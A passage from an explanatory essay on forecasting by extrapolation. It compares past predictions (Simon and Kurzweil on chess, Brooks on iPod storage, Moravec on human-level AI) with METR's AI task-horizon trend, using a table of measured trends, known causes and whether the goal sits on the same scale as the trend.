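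Three things made this possible. Chess programs had improved steadily for about twenty years, so there was a measured trend. People also knew that the programs were improving mainly because faster computers could look further ahead, and computers were still getting faster. Finally, the trend and the goal were both about playing strength, so a program that kept improving would eventually play better than the champion. Simon had the same goal in 1957 but only a few weak programs to go on, with no measured trend and no known cause of steady improvement.

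Extrapolation can fail when the cause of a trend disappears, as happened with iPod storage. For about $400, a buyer got 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. Brooks used to extrapolate this doubling for the sponsors of his laboratory at MIT. If it had continued, a 2017 iPod would have had 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year had 256. No one could have predicted the slowdown from the storage figures alone, because storage had been growing to meet customers' demand for room for their music and videos, and growth slowed once they had enough.

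| Extrapolation | Measured trend | Known cause that continued | Goal on the same scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: from early programs to a chess champion in ten years | No | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1990: from chess results to a champion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost exactly right |
| Brooks: from iPod storage to much larger iPods | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988: from computing power to human-level AI | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
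| From METR's horizons to month-long software tasks | Yes | Partly | Yes | Open |
| From METR's horizons to human-level AI | Yes | Partly | Only in part | Open |

More computing power, better training methods and more spending have all contributed to METR's trend, but nobody can say exactly how much each one matters. Forecasters can still watch these factors. If companies stopped increasing their spending, that would be a reason to expect slower progress, even before the slowdown showed up in the time horizons.

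A forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks uses the same measure as METR's data. A forecaster who predicts human-level AI also has to argue that a system able to do such tasks could do the rest of people's intellectual work, or could soon learn to. METR's measure comes closer to meeting Muehlhauser's two conditions than anything he knew of in 2013, but its tasks cover only part of people's intellectual work, so the trend alone can't show that such a system could do the rest.
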